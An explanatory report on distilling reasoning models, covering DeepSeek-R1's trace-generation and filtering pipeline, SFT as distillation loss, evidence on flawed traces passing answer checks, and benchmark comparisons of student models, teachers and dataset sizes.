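# Training AI Models on the Outputs of Reasoning Models

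## What reasoning traces are and why developers train on them

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. The text of those steps for one problem is a reasoning trace. Developers collect these traces and train other models on them. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., 2025) calls this the standard recipe for building capable small language models.

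Suppose someone asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 30 are divisible by 2 or by 3. A model that answers at once might print 20, or just as easily 25. A reasoning model might first write something like this:

> Half of the numbers are multiples of 2, so 15. There are 10 multiples of 3. That makes 25. Wait, 6 and 12 are on both lists, so some numbers count twice. The multiples of 6 are 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, which is 5 of them. 25 − 5 = 20.

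The answer, 20, comes next. Real traces mix calculation, doubt and correction in the same way, but run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a trace from an early version of R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model squares both sides of an equation, rearranges, writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between a pair of markers, so a simple program can separate the trace from the answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes this step as Parse(y) = (r, a), where y is the whole output, r the trace and a the answer.

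### How a reasoning model comes about

Training begins with a base model, which has only been pre-trained to predict text from a very large dataset. DeepSeek's base model, for example, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to predict the tokens of chosen example answers, written by people or by another model. Training on ordinary question-and-answer examples produces a chat model, which answers without a separate long trace. A hybrid model can either produce a trace in its thinking mode or answer directly in its non-thinking mode.

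In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem several times, and attempts that pass an automatic check earn a reward. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which modified RL from human feedback by replacing the reward model, a network that estimates how much people would like a response, with a verification function. For mathematics, the function can compare the final number with a known answer, and for code, it can run the program against tests. It does not grade the intermediate steps. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying this training directly to its base model, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while the responses grew steadily longer. Many developers precede the RL with a cold start, a small round of SFT that teaches the reasoning format.

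The AIME figures are pass@1 scores, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. Evaluators usually estimate pass@k by sampling more than k attempts per problem. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate for that problem is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer in four attempts, the estimates are 0.25 for pass@1 and 0.5 for pass@2.

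Rejection sampling uses the gap between those two numbers. A developer generates several answers per problem and keeps only the ones that pass a check. If 5 of 16 attempts at the counting problem end in 20, those 5 go into the dataset and the other 11 are discarded. This produces training examples, but no weights change until a later round of SFT. If the check covers only the final answer, a trace that reached 20 through two errors that cancel out is also kept.

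### Distillation and its loss

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or the token probabilities of another, the teacher. In off-policy distillation the student learns from text the teacher wrote. (In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token of it.)

The term "distillation" goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to match the probabilities that a large one gave to every class, including the wrong ones. On the MNIST handwritten digits, this cut the small network's test errors from 146 to 74, compared with 67 for the large network.

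A language model can learn the same way. At each position in the teacher's text, the loss measures how far the student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary lie from the teacher's, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and training pushes the sum of these distances down. That takes the teacher's full list of probabilities at every position, which outsiders seldom have. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, show what is left when only the text is available. They replace each divergence with the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probability for the single token the teacher actually produced, an estimate that is right on average. The teacher's term does not depend on the student, so it drops out. What remains is the ordinary SFT loss:

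L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, y₁ to y_T are the teacher's tokens (trace first, then answer), and p is the probability the student assigns to each token given the problem and all earlier tokens. SFT on a teacher's traces is therefore distillation from sampled tokens, and anyone with the text can do it.

If the student gives the tokens "25", "−" and "5" from the example above probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, their negative natural logarithms are 0.223, 2.303 and 0.693, and the loss is their sum, 3.219. Most of the loss comes from the minus sign, because the student gave a high probability to the working stopping at 25, while the teacher's text goes on to subtract. A training step therefore pushes hardest to raise the probability of the minus sign. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the other two stay the same, the loss falls to about 1.83.

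The formula doesn't account for whether the teacher's text is true, so it trains the student to reproduce wrong steps just as it does right ones. This is why developers put so much work into filtering.

### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

The answer alone to the counting problem gives the student a token or two to learn from. The trace gives dozens, including the subtraction that a careless solver leaves out. RL has a similar disadvantage because each attempt yields a fixed amount of feedback however long it is, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *On-Policy Distillation*. The model therefore learns that 25 was wrong but not where the mistake happened.

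*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) proves a formal version of this intuition. An unknown rule from a given family maps a string to its next symbol. Applying the rule T times produces a chain of T symbols, the last of which is the answer. One learner sees only problems and answers, while another sees the full chains, and both must predict the answer to a new problem. With full chains, the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy does not depend on T. With answers only, it can stay constant as T grows, increase in proportion to T, or increase at almost any rate in between, depending on the family of rules. These results hold for families of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a family can fit. A related analysis, *CoT Information* (2025), compares the value of an example with its chain to that of one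 without, using a ratio that is never below 1.

Both results assume that the learner can represent the true rule. A small student may be unable to represent what a large teacher computes, so the theory does not settle whether real students benefit.

Training on worked reasoning predates today's reasoning models. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model write rationales for questions, kept those that led to the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the process. The method reached 89.5% on addition problems, compared with 76.3% for a baseline without rationales, and beat direct training on the answers by 12.5 points on a test of commonsense questions. According to *TraceForge* (2026), Orca (2023) instead learned from explanation traces that larger models had generated. DeepSeek later used the same approach to train smaller models on R1's reasoning.

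The cleanest recent comparison is the one by Boizard and colleagues. They took a single hybrid teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it respond to the same prompts twice, with thinking mode on and with it off. They then trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set or the other and ran them on 18 benchmarks. The off-mode responses are ordinary short replies, which may include a little working, so if anything the test understates the gap between a trace and a bare answer. At equal student size, traces won in 28 of 40 comparisons. After training on general-purpose prompts, the average scores on two kinds of task were:

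| Student size | Open-ended mathematics, short replies | Open-ended mathematics, traces | General multiple choice, short replies | General multiple choice, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

In mathematics, a 3B student trained on traces did slightly better than a 14B student trained without them. The smallest student, though, did worse on general multiple-choice questions when trained on traces. When the training prompts were all mathematical, its score on general open-ended tasks fell from 31.8 with short replies to 8.2 with traces.

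Other results mostly agree. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), which covers questions with conflicting evidence, adding the trace to the training target raised answer quality by 11.6 points for one student and 16.8 for another. The runs with traces also had 3–6% more source examples, but that probably explains little of the gain. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found gains outside mathematics too. SFT on mathematics and science traces raised a Qwen student's score on a suite of ten science benchmarks from 37.1 to 42.8 and a Llama student's from 31.3 to 38.6. However, the paper compares each student with the same model before this training, not with one trained on answers alone.

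The extra signal makes training and use more expensive. In the comparison by Boizard and colleagues, the traces were 5 to 20 times as long as the short replies, and costs rose in proportion. When they compared students at equal compute instead of equal model size, the ranking mostly reversed, and a larger student trained on short replies usually did better. On general multiple choice, a 7B student trained on short replies used a fifth of the training compute to match a 3B student trained on traces. Traces remained competitive only on open-ended tasks, and mainly for students of 7B or larger.

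It is also unclear whether the number of training tokens explains the benefit. In experiments with on-policy distillation, Liu and colleagues kept the teacher's score on only one or two tokens per attempt, about 0.05% of the total, and in most cases the students did as well as or better than they did with scores on every token. This setting differs from SFT on a teacher's text, so the finding may not carry over, but it suggests that students can get much of the benefit from a few decisive steps.

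### Three uses of the same data

The most familiar use of reasoning traces is to train a smaller model, which is cheaper to run. DeepSeek released several small models trained on R1's traces, and they outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

A developer can also train a successor model, a later model of its own that is at least as large as the teacher. This doesn't produce a smaller model, and it is less obvious what the successor could learn from a teacher no larger than itself. Rejection sampling is part of the explanation. A teacher that solves a hard problem once in 16 attempts still supplies one correct trace, and a successor trained on that trace may solve the problem more often. R1 is an example. Guo and colleagues describe how it acquired the reasoning ability of R1-Zero, a model built on the same base, through a pipeline of rejection sampling, SFT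 and RL.

The third use is to train a rival's model. The loss is the same, but the teacher's owner has not agreed to the training, and the rival normally has only the text that the owner's service returns. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls distillation a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely apply to their own models. But it accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic says some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning behind a response it had already completed.

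### Grades of evidence

Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data, so this report grades every claim about what a developer trained on by its source. A claim is *documented* if it appears in the developer's own paper or model card, *stated* if a named employee made it, *reported* if it rests on press accounts with unnamed sources, and *alleged* if it comes from an accuser.

The grade reflects who made a claim, not whether the claim is true. DeepSeek's use of R1 to train smaller models is documented. Its use of Claude is graded as alleged because Anthropic holds the network addresses and request records behind that conclusion. This is so even though Anthropic gives exact counts and says it traced the accounts to specific researchers.

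## Producing and filtering a set of reasoning traces

DeepSeek trained R1 and the small models released alongside it on 804,745 examples. *DeepSeek-R1* documents the four steps the company used to make these examples: RL on the base model, a small rewritten dataset for the cold start, another round of RL, and large-scale sampling from the resulting model.

### Making the traces readable

R1-Zero reached 77.9% on AIME 2024, but its traces were poor training data. They were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, the main languages of the base model's pre-training data. After the trace, R1-Zero gave the answer without explaining it to the user.

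DeepSeek built a cold-start set from several thousand prompts. It sampled multiple traces per prompt from R1-Zero and kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. A program checked the mathematical answers, and simple rules removed traces that were repetitive or mixed languages. Human annotators then rewrote some of the traces in a conversational style. A language model rewrote more of them, with the annotators' versions as examples in its prompt, and people checked the results. Finally, DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model built on the same base as R1-Zero, polished the reasoning, translated it into the language of the question and wrote a short solution from each trace. DeepSeek instructed V3 not to add any step to the solution that was missing from the trace.

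The coding problems needed extra work because 7,655 of them came from Codeforces and AtCoder, competition sites that do not publish their tests. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek used submissions known to be correct to remove invalid tests, then selected the tests that submissions known to be wrong failed.

DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on the readable cold-start set to produce Dev1, which scored only 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero. Dev1 was much better at following instructions, scoring 71.7 on IF-Eval against R1-Zero's 46.6. DeepSeek attributes the weaker reasoning to the small size of the cold-start set. A round of RL then raised the AIME score to 74.0%. This round also included a reward equal to the proportion of words in the trace that were in the target language. When DeepSeek tested that reward separately on a 7B model, it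 kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding scores. The checkpoint at the end of the RL round, Dev2, generated most of the large dataset.

### Sampling 600,000 reasoning examples

Dev2 answered each prompt several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct responses. As in the earlier RL, DeepSeek used fixed rules to check responses where possible. The new prompts also included questions whose answers a rule cannot compare reliably, so V3 judged the responses to these. It received the question, a reference answer and Dev2's response, wrote an analysis and labelled the response correct or incorrect. DeepSeek instructed it to accept a response only if both the reasoning and the conclusion agreed with the reference.

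DeepSeek also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks because, it says, the output was sometimes chaotic and difficult to read. These filters therefore serve readability more than accuracy. About 600,000 examples remained.

### The other 200,000 and the style of the thinking text

The rest of the set covers tasks such as writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek reused part of V3's SFT data here and added software engineering tasks. For some prompts, it had V3, a chat model, write out a chain of thought before answering. It included no trace for simple messages such as "hello".

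DeepSeek's rules called for thinking written in short paragraphs and a conversational tone, without technical formatting such as Markdown. Above all, a trace should begin by considering who the user is, what situation they are in and what they need, including needs they have not mentioned. Annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy. The cold-start examples follow a similar plan. They are written in the first person and start by making sense of the problem, then reason through it with reflection and verification.

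One visible result is that R1 often writes "I", while R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek says it chose this style mainly for product reasons, because users find it more engaging. It also warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid thinking mostly reflects DeepSeek's design and isn't a sign of human-like intelligence. A student model trained on these traces learns the style along with the reasoning.

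### What the finished set contains

Multiplying the number of examples in each domain by their average length gives the total amount of text:

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Total tokens (millions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 2,409 | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 1,570 | 36.4% |
| Science (STEM) | 10,124 | 4,929 | 50 | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 28 | 0.7% |
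| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 252 | 5.9% |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 | 4,310 | 100% |

The set contains about 4.3 billion tokens. Mathematics and code account for 75% of the examples but 92% of the tokens, and SFT computes a loss on every token. General tasks make up 22% of the examples and only 6% of the tokens. The four reasoning domains total about 627,000 examples, slightly more than the 600,000 DeepSeek mentions, probably because the code row includes some of the software engineering tasks that DeepSeek counts as non-reasoning data.

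Once the models existed, producing the data took 5,000 GPU hours by DeepSeek's account, which would cost $10,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That is about 3% of the 147,000 GPU hours it reports for training R1-Zero and R1 and producing the data.

In its section on distillation, *DeepSeek-R1* describes the 800,000 samples as generated with DeepSeek-R1, but they were produced before the finished R1 existed. The reasoning traces came from an earlier checkpoint, Dev2, and V3 wrote some of the other samples. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on this set to get another checkpoint, Dev3, and a last round of RL turned Dev3 into R1. That round mainly improved general helpfulness. Dev2 scored 73.2 on the chat benchmark ArenaHard and R1 scored 92.3, while their AIME scores were 74.0% and 79.8%. The small "R1" students were therefore trained on reasoning traces from an earlier checkpoint,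 and none of their training text reflected R1's final round of RL.

### What the filters let through

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often solutions to hard problems reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Three leading models attempted 79 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, and physicists and language models checked each solution for its first false step. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a correct answer and sound reasoning, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but a mistake in the reasoning. Filtering for correct answers would therefore keep 154 solutions, 16% of which contain a mistake. The labels for the 24 solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning are the least certain, since the lead author had to settle 16 of them.

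The share of correct answers reached through invalid reasoning probably rises with difficulty. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained only on valid solutions to grade-school math problems solved problems deeper than any in its training data. The derivation was invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers at a depth of 15, 7.5% at 20, and 31.6% at 23. A filter that checks only the final answer is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where correct traces are also scarcest.

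Keeping only traces with correct final answers removes a lot of bad reasoning. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models counted the defects in one model's solutions to AIME 2026. Solutions with a wrong answer had 4.86 defects on average, 2.31 of them fatal to the argument, compared with 0.99 and 0.17 for solutions with a correct answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that most erroneous steps never feed into the final answer, often because the model abandons that approach. The student still trains on those steps if the trace is kept.

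A response can also reach a correct answer and then stray into irrelevant text. A code checker misses this because it runs only the program it extracts, but SFT uses the entire output. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) also describes a math response that passed the check even though it drifted into an unrelated discussion of spelling after working out that someone who needs 45 minutes to paint a wall can paint a fifth of it in 9.

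DeepSeek had V3 judge the reasoning as well as the answer, but V3 also saw the reference answer, and judges that see one seem to do little more than compare answers. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models solutions to judge, with and without a reference answer marked as correct. With the reference answer, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers, but they became no better at spotting false steps in solutions with correct answers. When the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the reference, the models objected less often, by 66 percentage points.

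*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reaches a similar result by inserting errors into mathematical solutions. Errors that left the final answer intact barely changed how often judges accepted a solution. Changing only the final number cut acceptance to 18% for V4-Flash and 34% for Qwen3.6. When the solution used the wrong value throughout, acceptance rose to 25% and 54% respectively, even though more of the reasoning was false.

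Errors in the answer key also lead judges to make mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the benchmark's questions and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or made no physical sense. When given a false reference answer, the judges objected to sound solutions 58 percentage points more often. In a data pipeline, such errors cause good traces to be discarded.

Rejection sampling also overrepresents easy problems. If the teacher attempts each problem 16 times, a problem it solves 15 times supplies 15 traces, one it solves once supplies one, and one it never solves supplies none. A developer can reduce this imbalance by capping the number of traces per problem, but the unsolved problems will still be missing. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), keeping only traces with correct answers reduced the dataset from 1,000 traces to 421. Most of the removed traces were long, exploratory attempts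 at difficult problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. A model trained on all 1,000 traces adjusted the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem, while one trained on the 421 largely did not, although the difference in dataset size may explain part of this.

### Which choices affect the student

The broadest evidence comes from Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, an open project that ran more than 1,000 experiments on building trace datasets. The researchers varied one step at a time, generated 31,600 examples for each variant and fine-tuned the same 7B chat model on them. They then averaged its scores on eight mathematics, code and science benchmarks. The winning option at each step usually became the default for the next. Some of the comparisons were:

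| Choice | Option and average score | Alternative and average score |
|---|---|---|
| Source of code questions | Best of 27 sources: 38.8 | Worst: 21.6 |
| Number of code sources mixed | Two: 41.3 | Sixteen: 36.4 |
| Selection of mathematics questions | Those that draw the longest responses: 41.9 | Random: 35.2 |
| Selection of mathematics answers | Those a model judges correct: 40.0 | Random: 41.6 |
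| Teacher for mathematics | QwQ-32B: 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1: 41.6 |

The choice of questions had the largest effect. Filtering the answers had so little effect that the project dropped it. To test a filter, the researchers generated 63,200 answers and kept 31,600, but no filter clearly beat training on all the answers in any domain.

This result is limited because the unfiltered set was twice as large, so models trained on it also trained for longer. On code, models trained on half as much data, selected by a text classifier, scored 42.3, compared with 42.2 for the unfiltered set and 39.8 for a random half. Filtering can therefore reduce the compute needed for training even if it doesn't improve the best score. The tests also didn't include a check like DeepSeek's. The correctness filters relied on a small model, GPT-4o-mini, which either judged each answer without a reference or picked out the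 most common answer.

Guha and colleagues tested a rule similar to DeepSeek's paragraph rule. With code data, removing answers with any paragraph of more than 750 words lowered the student's average score to 30.3, nearly ten points below the result for a random half of the data. With mathematics data, the mathematics scores held up, but coding scores fell from 14.9 to 5.7. DeepSeek does not give its own threshold, so its rule may have been milder. Keeping only answers in a single language changed results by at most about a point in either direction. Readability filters can evidently lower a student's scores, so a developer who wants them for users' sake should measure that effect.

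Solutions with wrong answers are also useful for training. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems and split them into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect ones. Students trained only on the incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones, and 94.7% of their improvement over the base model. The researchers conclude that students mainly learn how to organise knowledge they already have into sustained step-by-step work.

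The results for incorrect solutions call for caution, partly because these solutions come disproportionately from harder problems, which may have made up for some of the damage from their errors. The teacher in the main experiment also ran in non-thinking mode, so its solutions were not the long traces of a reasoning model, although tests with other teachers showed the same pattern. Adding five incorrect solutions for each of 512 correct ones raised a small student's average from 20.4% to 26.4%, but the benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew.

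If students mostly pick up habits, they should pick up bad ones too, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* suggests they do. A model trained on solutions that included unnecessary quantities produced solutions without them only 40% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a model trained on solutions that left them out. Checking the final answer doesn't catch these quantities, so examining how a trace is written may be more useful than checking its answer a second time.

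Yu and colleagues also found that 500 problems with 128 samples each worked as well as 16,000 problems with four. Guha and colleagues likewise settled on 16 answers per question for their final dataset of 1.2 million examples. Yu and colleagues took all their problems from one collection, so their result is consistent with the large effect of question choice in OpenThoughts if the kind of question matters more than the number of different questions.

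A stronger model is not always a better teacher. R1 beats Alibaba's QwQ-32B by 8 points on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, yet QwQ-32B produced better students in the OpenThoughts experiments. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025), students of AM-Thinking-v1 outscored students of both R1 and the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. Their training loss was also lower throughout, which suggests that AM-Thinking-v1's text was easier to predict.

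*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation by distinguishing whether a trace is correct from whether it is reachable, meaning that the student could plausibly have produced each step itself. When the teacher's style is too different from the student's, the student deviates slightly at each step, and over a long trace these deviations build up until it reaches situations its training never covered. The findings in *Shape of Thought* (2025) are consistent with this. Model-generated traces that ended in a wrong answer could teach a student more than correct human-written solutions, and paraphrasing the human solutions to sound more like a model made them more effective.

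Developers can also select among correct traces. *LARK* (2026) uses 5,000 problems, each with 33 verified traces from 11 teachers, and these traces still differ in length, style and how easily a given student learns from them. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) proposes collecting just 200 traces from each candidate teacher before any training and scoring how well they suit the student. Teachers chosen this way came close to the best available, and the method worked better than picking the largest teacher. However, scores based on probability can favour repetitive text, as *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* found with selection by likelihood.

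DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples for R1 and for six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, without tailoring the data to each model.

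## Fine-tuning a smaller model on a teacher's traces

The six smaller models belong to two openly available families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek trained them by off-policy distillation alone. It expected RL to improve them substantially but left it out to show what distillation could do by itself. *DeepSeek-R1* documents the settings. Each student went through the 800,000 examples two or three times, in batches of 64, with a context of up to 32,768 tokens. One pass takes about 12,600 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest student and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the largest, and fell gradually to a tenth of its starting value.

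These are the results DeepSeek published in early 2025, in percent:

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 8B student | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
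| 14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The 14B student beat QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba with more than twice as many parameters, on all four benchmarks. The student scored 69.7% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for QwQ-32B-Preview.

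The students differ in their starting models as well as in size. The two smallest started from models that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, and the largest started from an instruction-tuned model. This may be why the 70B student did slightly worse than the 32B student on AIME.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a 32B model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, by RL on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or over five million attempts in total. This model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student. It also scored lower on GPQA Diamond (55.0% against 62.1%) and LiveCodeBench (40.2% against 57.2%). DeepSeek concluded that distilling a stronger model works very well, while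 RL on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation.

The two models had the same starting weights and took the same tests, but the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which was 147,000 GPU hours on top of pre-training a base model with 671 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the student takes much less. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 394 GPU hours to fine-tune a 32B model on 59,000 traces. At that rate, 800,000 examples would take about 5,300 hours. Distillation therefore takes less compute for a developer who already has a teacher, or who can spread the compute for training one over many students, as DeepSeek did.

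The comparison also mixes the effect of the training method with that of the teacher's size. One student learned by imitation and the other by trial and error, but the imitated reasoning came from RL on a far larger model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two effects in a test where the teacher and student are the same size, 0.5B. RL raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 35.6% to 48.5%. Distilling the RL-trained version back into the original model gave 47.5%, slightly less than RL itself achieved. This is one small experiment on easy problems, but it suggests that DeepSeek's 32B student owed its lead to the strength of its teacher.

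There is also a theoretical reason to expect RL gains to transfer to the student. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses a task that requires a model to backtrack from wrong steps. Under one form of SFT, the computation needed to find an answer grows exponentially. SFT on the traces of an RL-trained model avoids this growth because the traces contain examples of backtracking.

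Later RL recipes have improved on DeepSeek's run. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that a model trained from the Qwen2.5-32B base with the RL method DAPO outperformed the corresponding distilled model. But the DAPO model's scores in that paper are all above 90%, so the tests were probably much easier than AIME. DAPO's developers reported 50% on AIME 2024, only three points above DeepSeek's RL model and far below the R1 student. DAPO therefore doesn't overturn DeepSeek's result on hard problems.

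RL seems to work even less well on smaller models. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7B model and a 16B model produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose that model because it came out before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its pre-training data could not have included reasoning traces. A 7B model fine-tuned on R1's traces scored higher still, at 55.5%, though it started from a newer model.

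Developers can also apply RL after distillation. In *DeepScaleR*, published in February 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5B student further by RL on about 40,000 mathematics problems, which raised its AIME 2024 score from about 29% to 43.1%. The majority-vote column in the table helps explain why the student had room to improve. Before RL, its most common answer was right for 52.7% of the problems, but a single attempt succeeded only 28.9% of the time, and RL can make the correct attempts more frequent. For a small model, it therefore appears best to distill first and then apply RL.

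### How many traces a student needs

Two projects from early 2025 obtained large gains from about 1,000 traces. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking answer them. They removed badly formatted items and every question that either of two Qwen chat models could solve, which left 24,496. They then sampled 1,000 of these across subjects, favouring questions with long traces. Only 53.6% of the selected traces had a correct answer.

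Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Inserting "Wait" each time the model would have stopped reasoning made it continue and raised the score further, to 56.7%.

Training on a thousand traces chosen at random gave only 36.7% on AIME 2024, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%. The test has 30 questions, so the full set beat the selected thousand, which gave 50.0%, by a single question. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points in favour of the selected thousand to 20 points in favour of the full set, so the experiment doesn't show whether the other 58,000 traces were useful.

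In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 817 problems selected from tens of millions. They discarded problems that a 7B mathematics model could solve in a few attempts and kept those that R1 and other strong models often failed to solve. The solutions came from people and from several models, including R1. The researchers read them and looked for clear structure, full explanations of difficult steps and frequent checking.

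The same Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 57.1% after training on this set. Training it instead on 114,000 traces from the OpenThoughts project gave 50.2%, and training it on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions gave 6.5%, well below its original score.

Ye and colleagues also varied the data while keeping the number of problems at 500. A model trained on the solutions they rated best scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than one trained on the solutions they rated worst. When R1 wrote all the solutions, replacing easy problems with past AIME problems added 16 points. Some of that increase may come from practising the test's format, but the model trained on the harder problems also scored highest on MATH-500.

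The two projects report different scores for the same model before fine-tuning, 26.7% and 16.5%. Muennighoff and colleagues had the model answer each question once, always choosing the most probable next token, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 random samples. Hariri and colleagues warn that a score depends on the whole evaluation procedure, including the prompt, sampling method and token budget, as well as on the model. A difference of a few points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one dataset is better.

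Comparisons between datasets that differ more in size suggest that more data still helps. Muennighoff and colleagues list Bespoke-32B, trained on 17,000 traces from R1, at 63.3% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's 32B student reached 72.6% with 800,000 examples. The teachers and starting models vary, so the trend is only suggestive. A small set can also take a lot of compute to make, since LIMO's selection required running several models over a very large pool of problems. About 1,000 good traces are enough to turn a capable 32B chat model into a reasoning model, but probably too few for it to reach its best performance.

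### When a strong teacher is too strong

Small students may not benefit from the best available teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten chat models on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. They compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and solutions from a 72B teacher with those from a 3B teacher. The average scores of the Qwen students on five mathematics benchmarks were:

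| Student | Short solutions | Long traces | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Long traces lowered the scores of students with up to 3B parameters and raised those of larger ones. The Llama students followed the same pattern. Mixing one part long traces with four parts short solutions gave the 3B Qwen student a score of 45.9, higher than either kind alone did. According to *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), other studies have likewise found that weaker students learn better from coarser steps, while stronger students can use finer ones.

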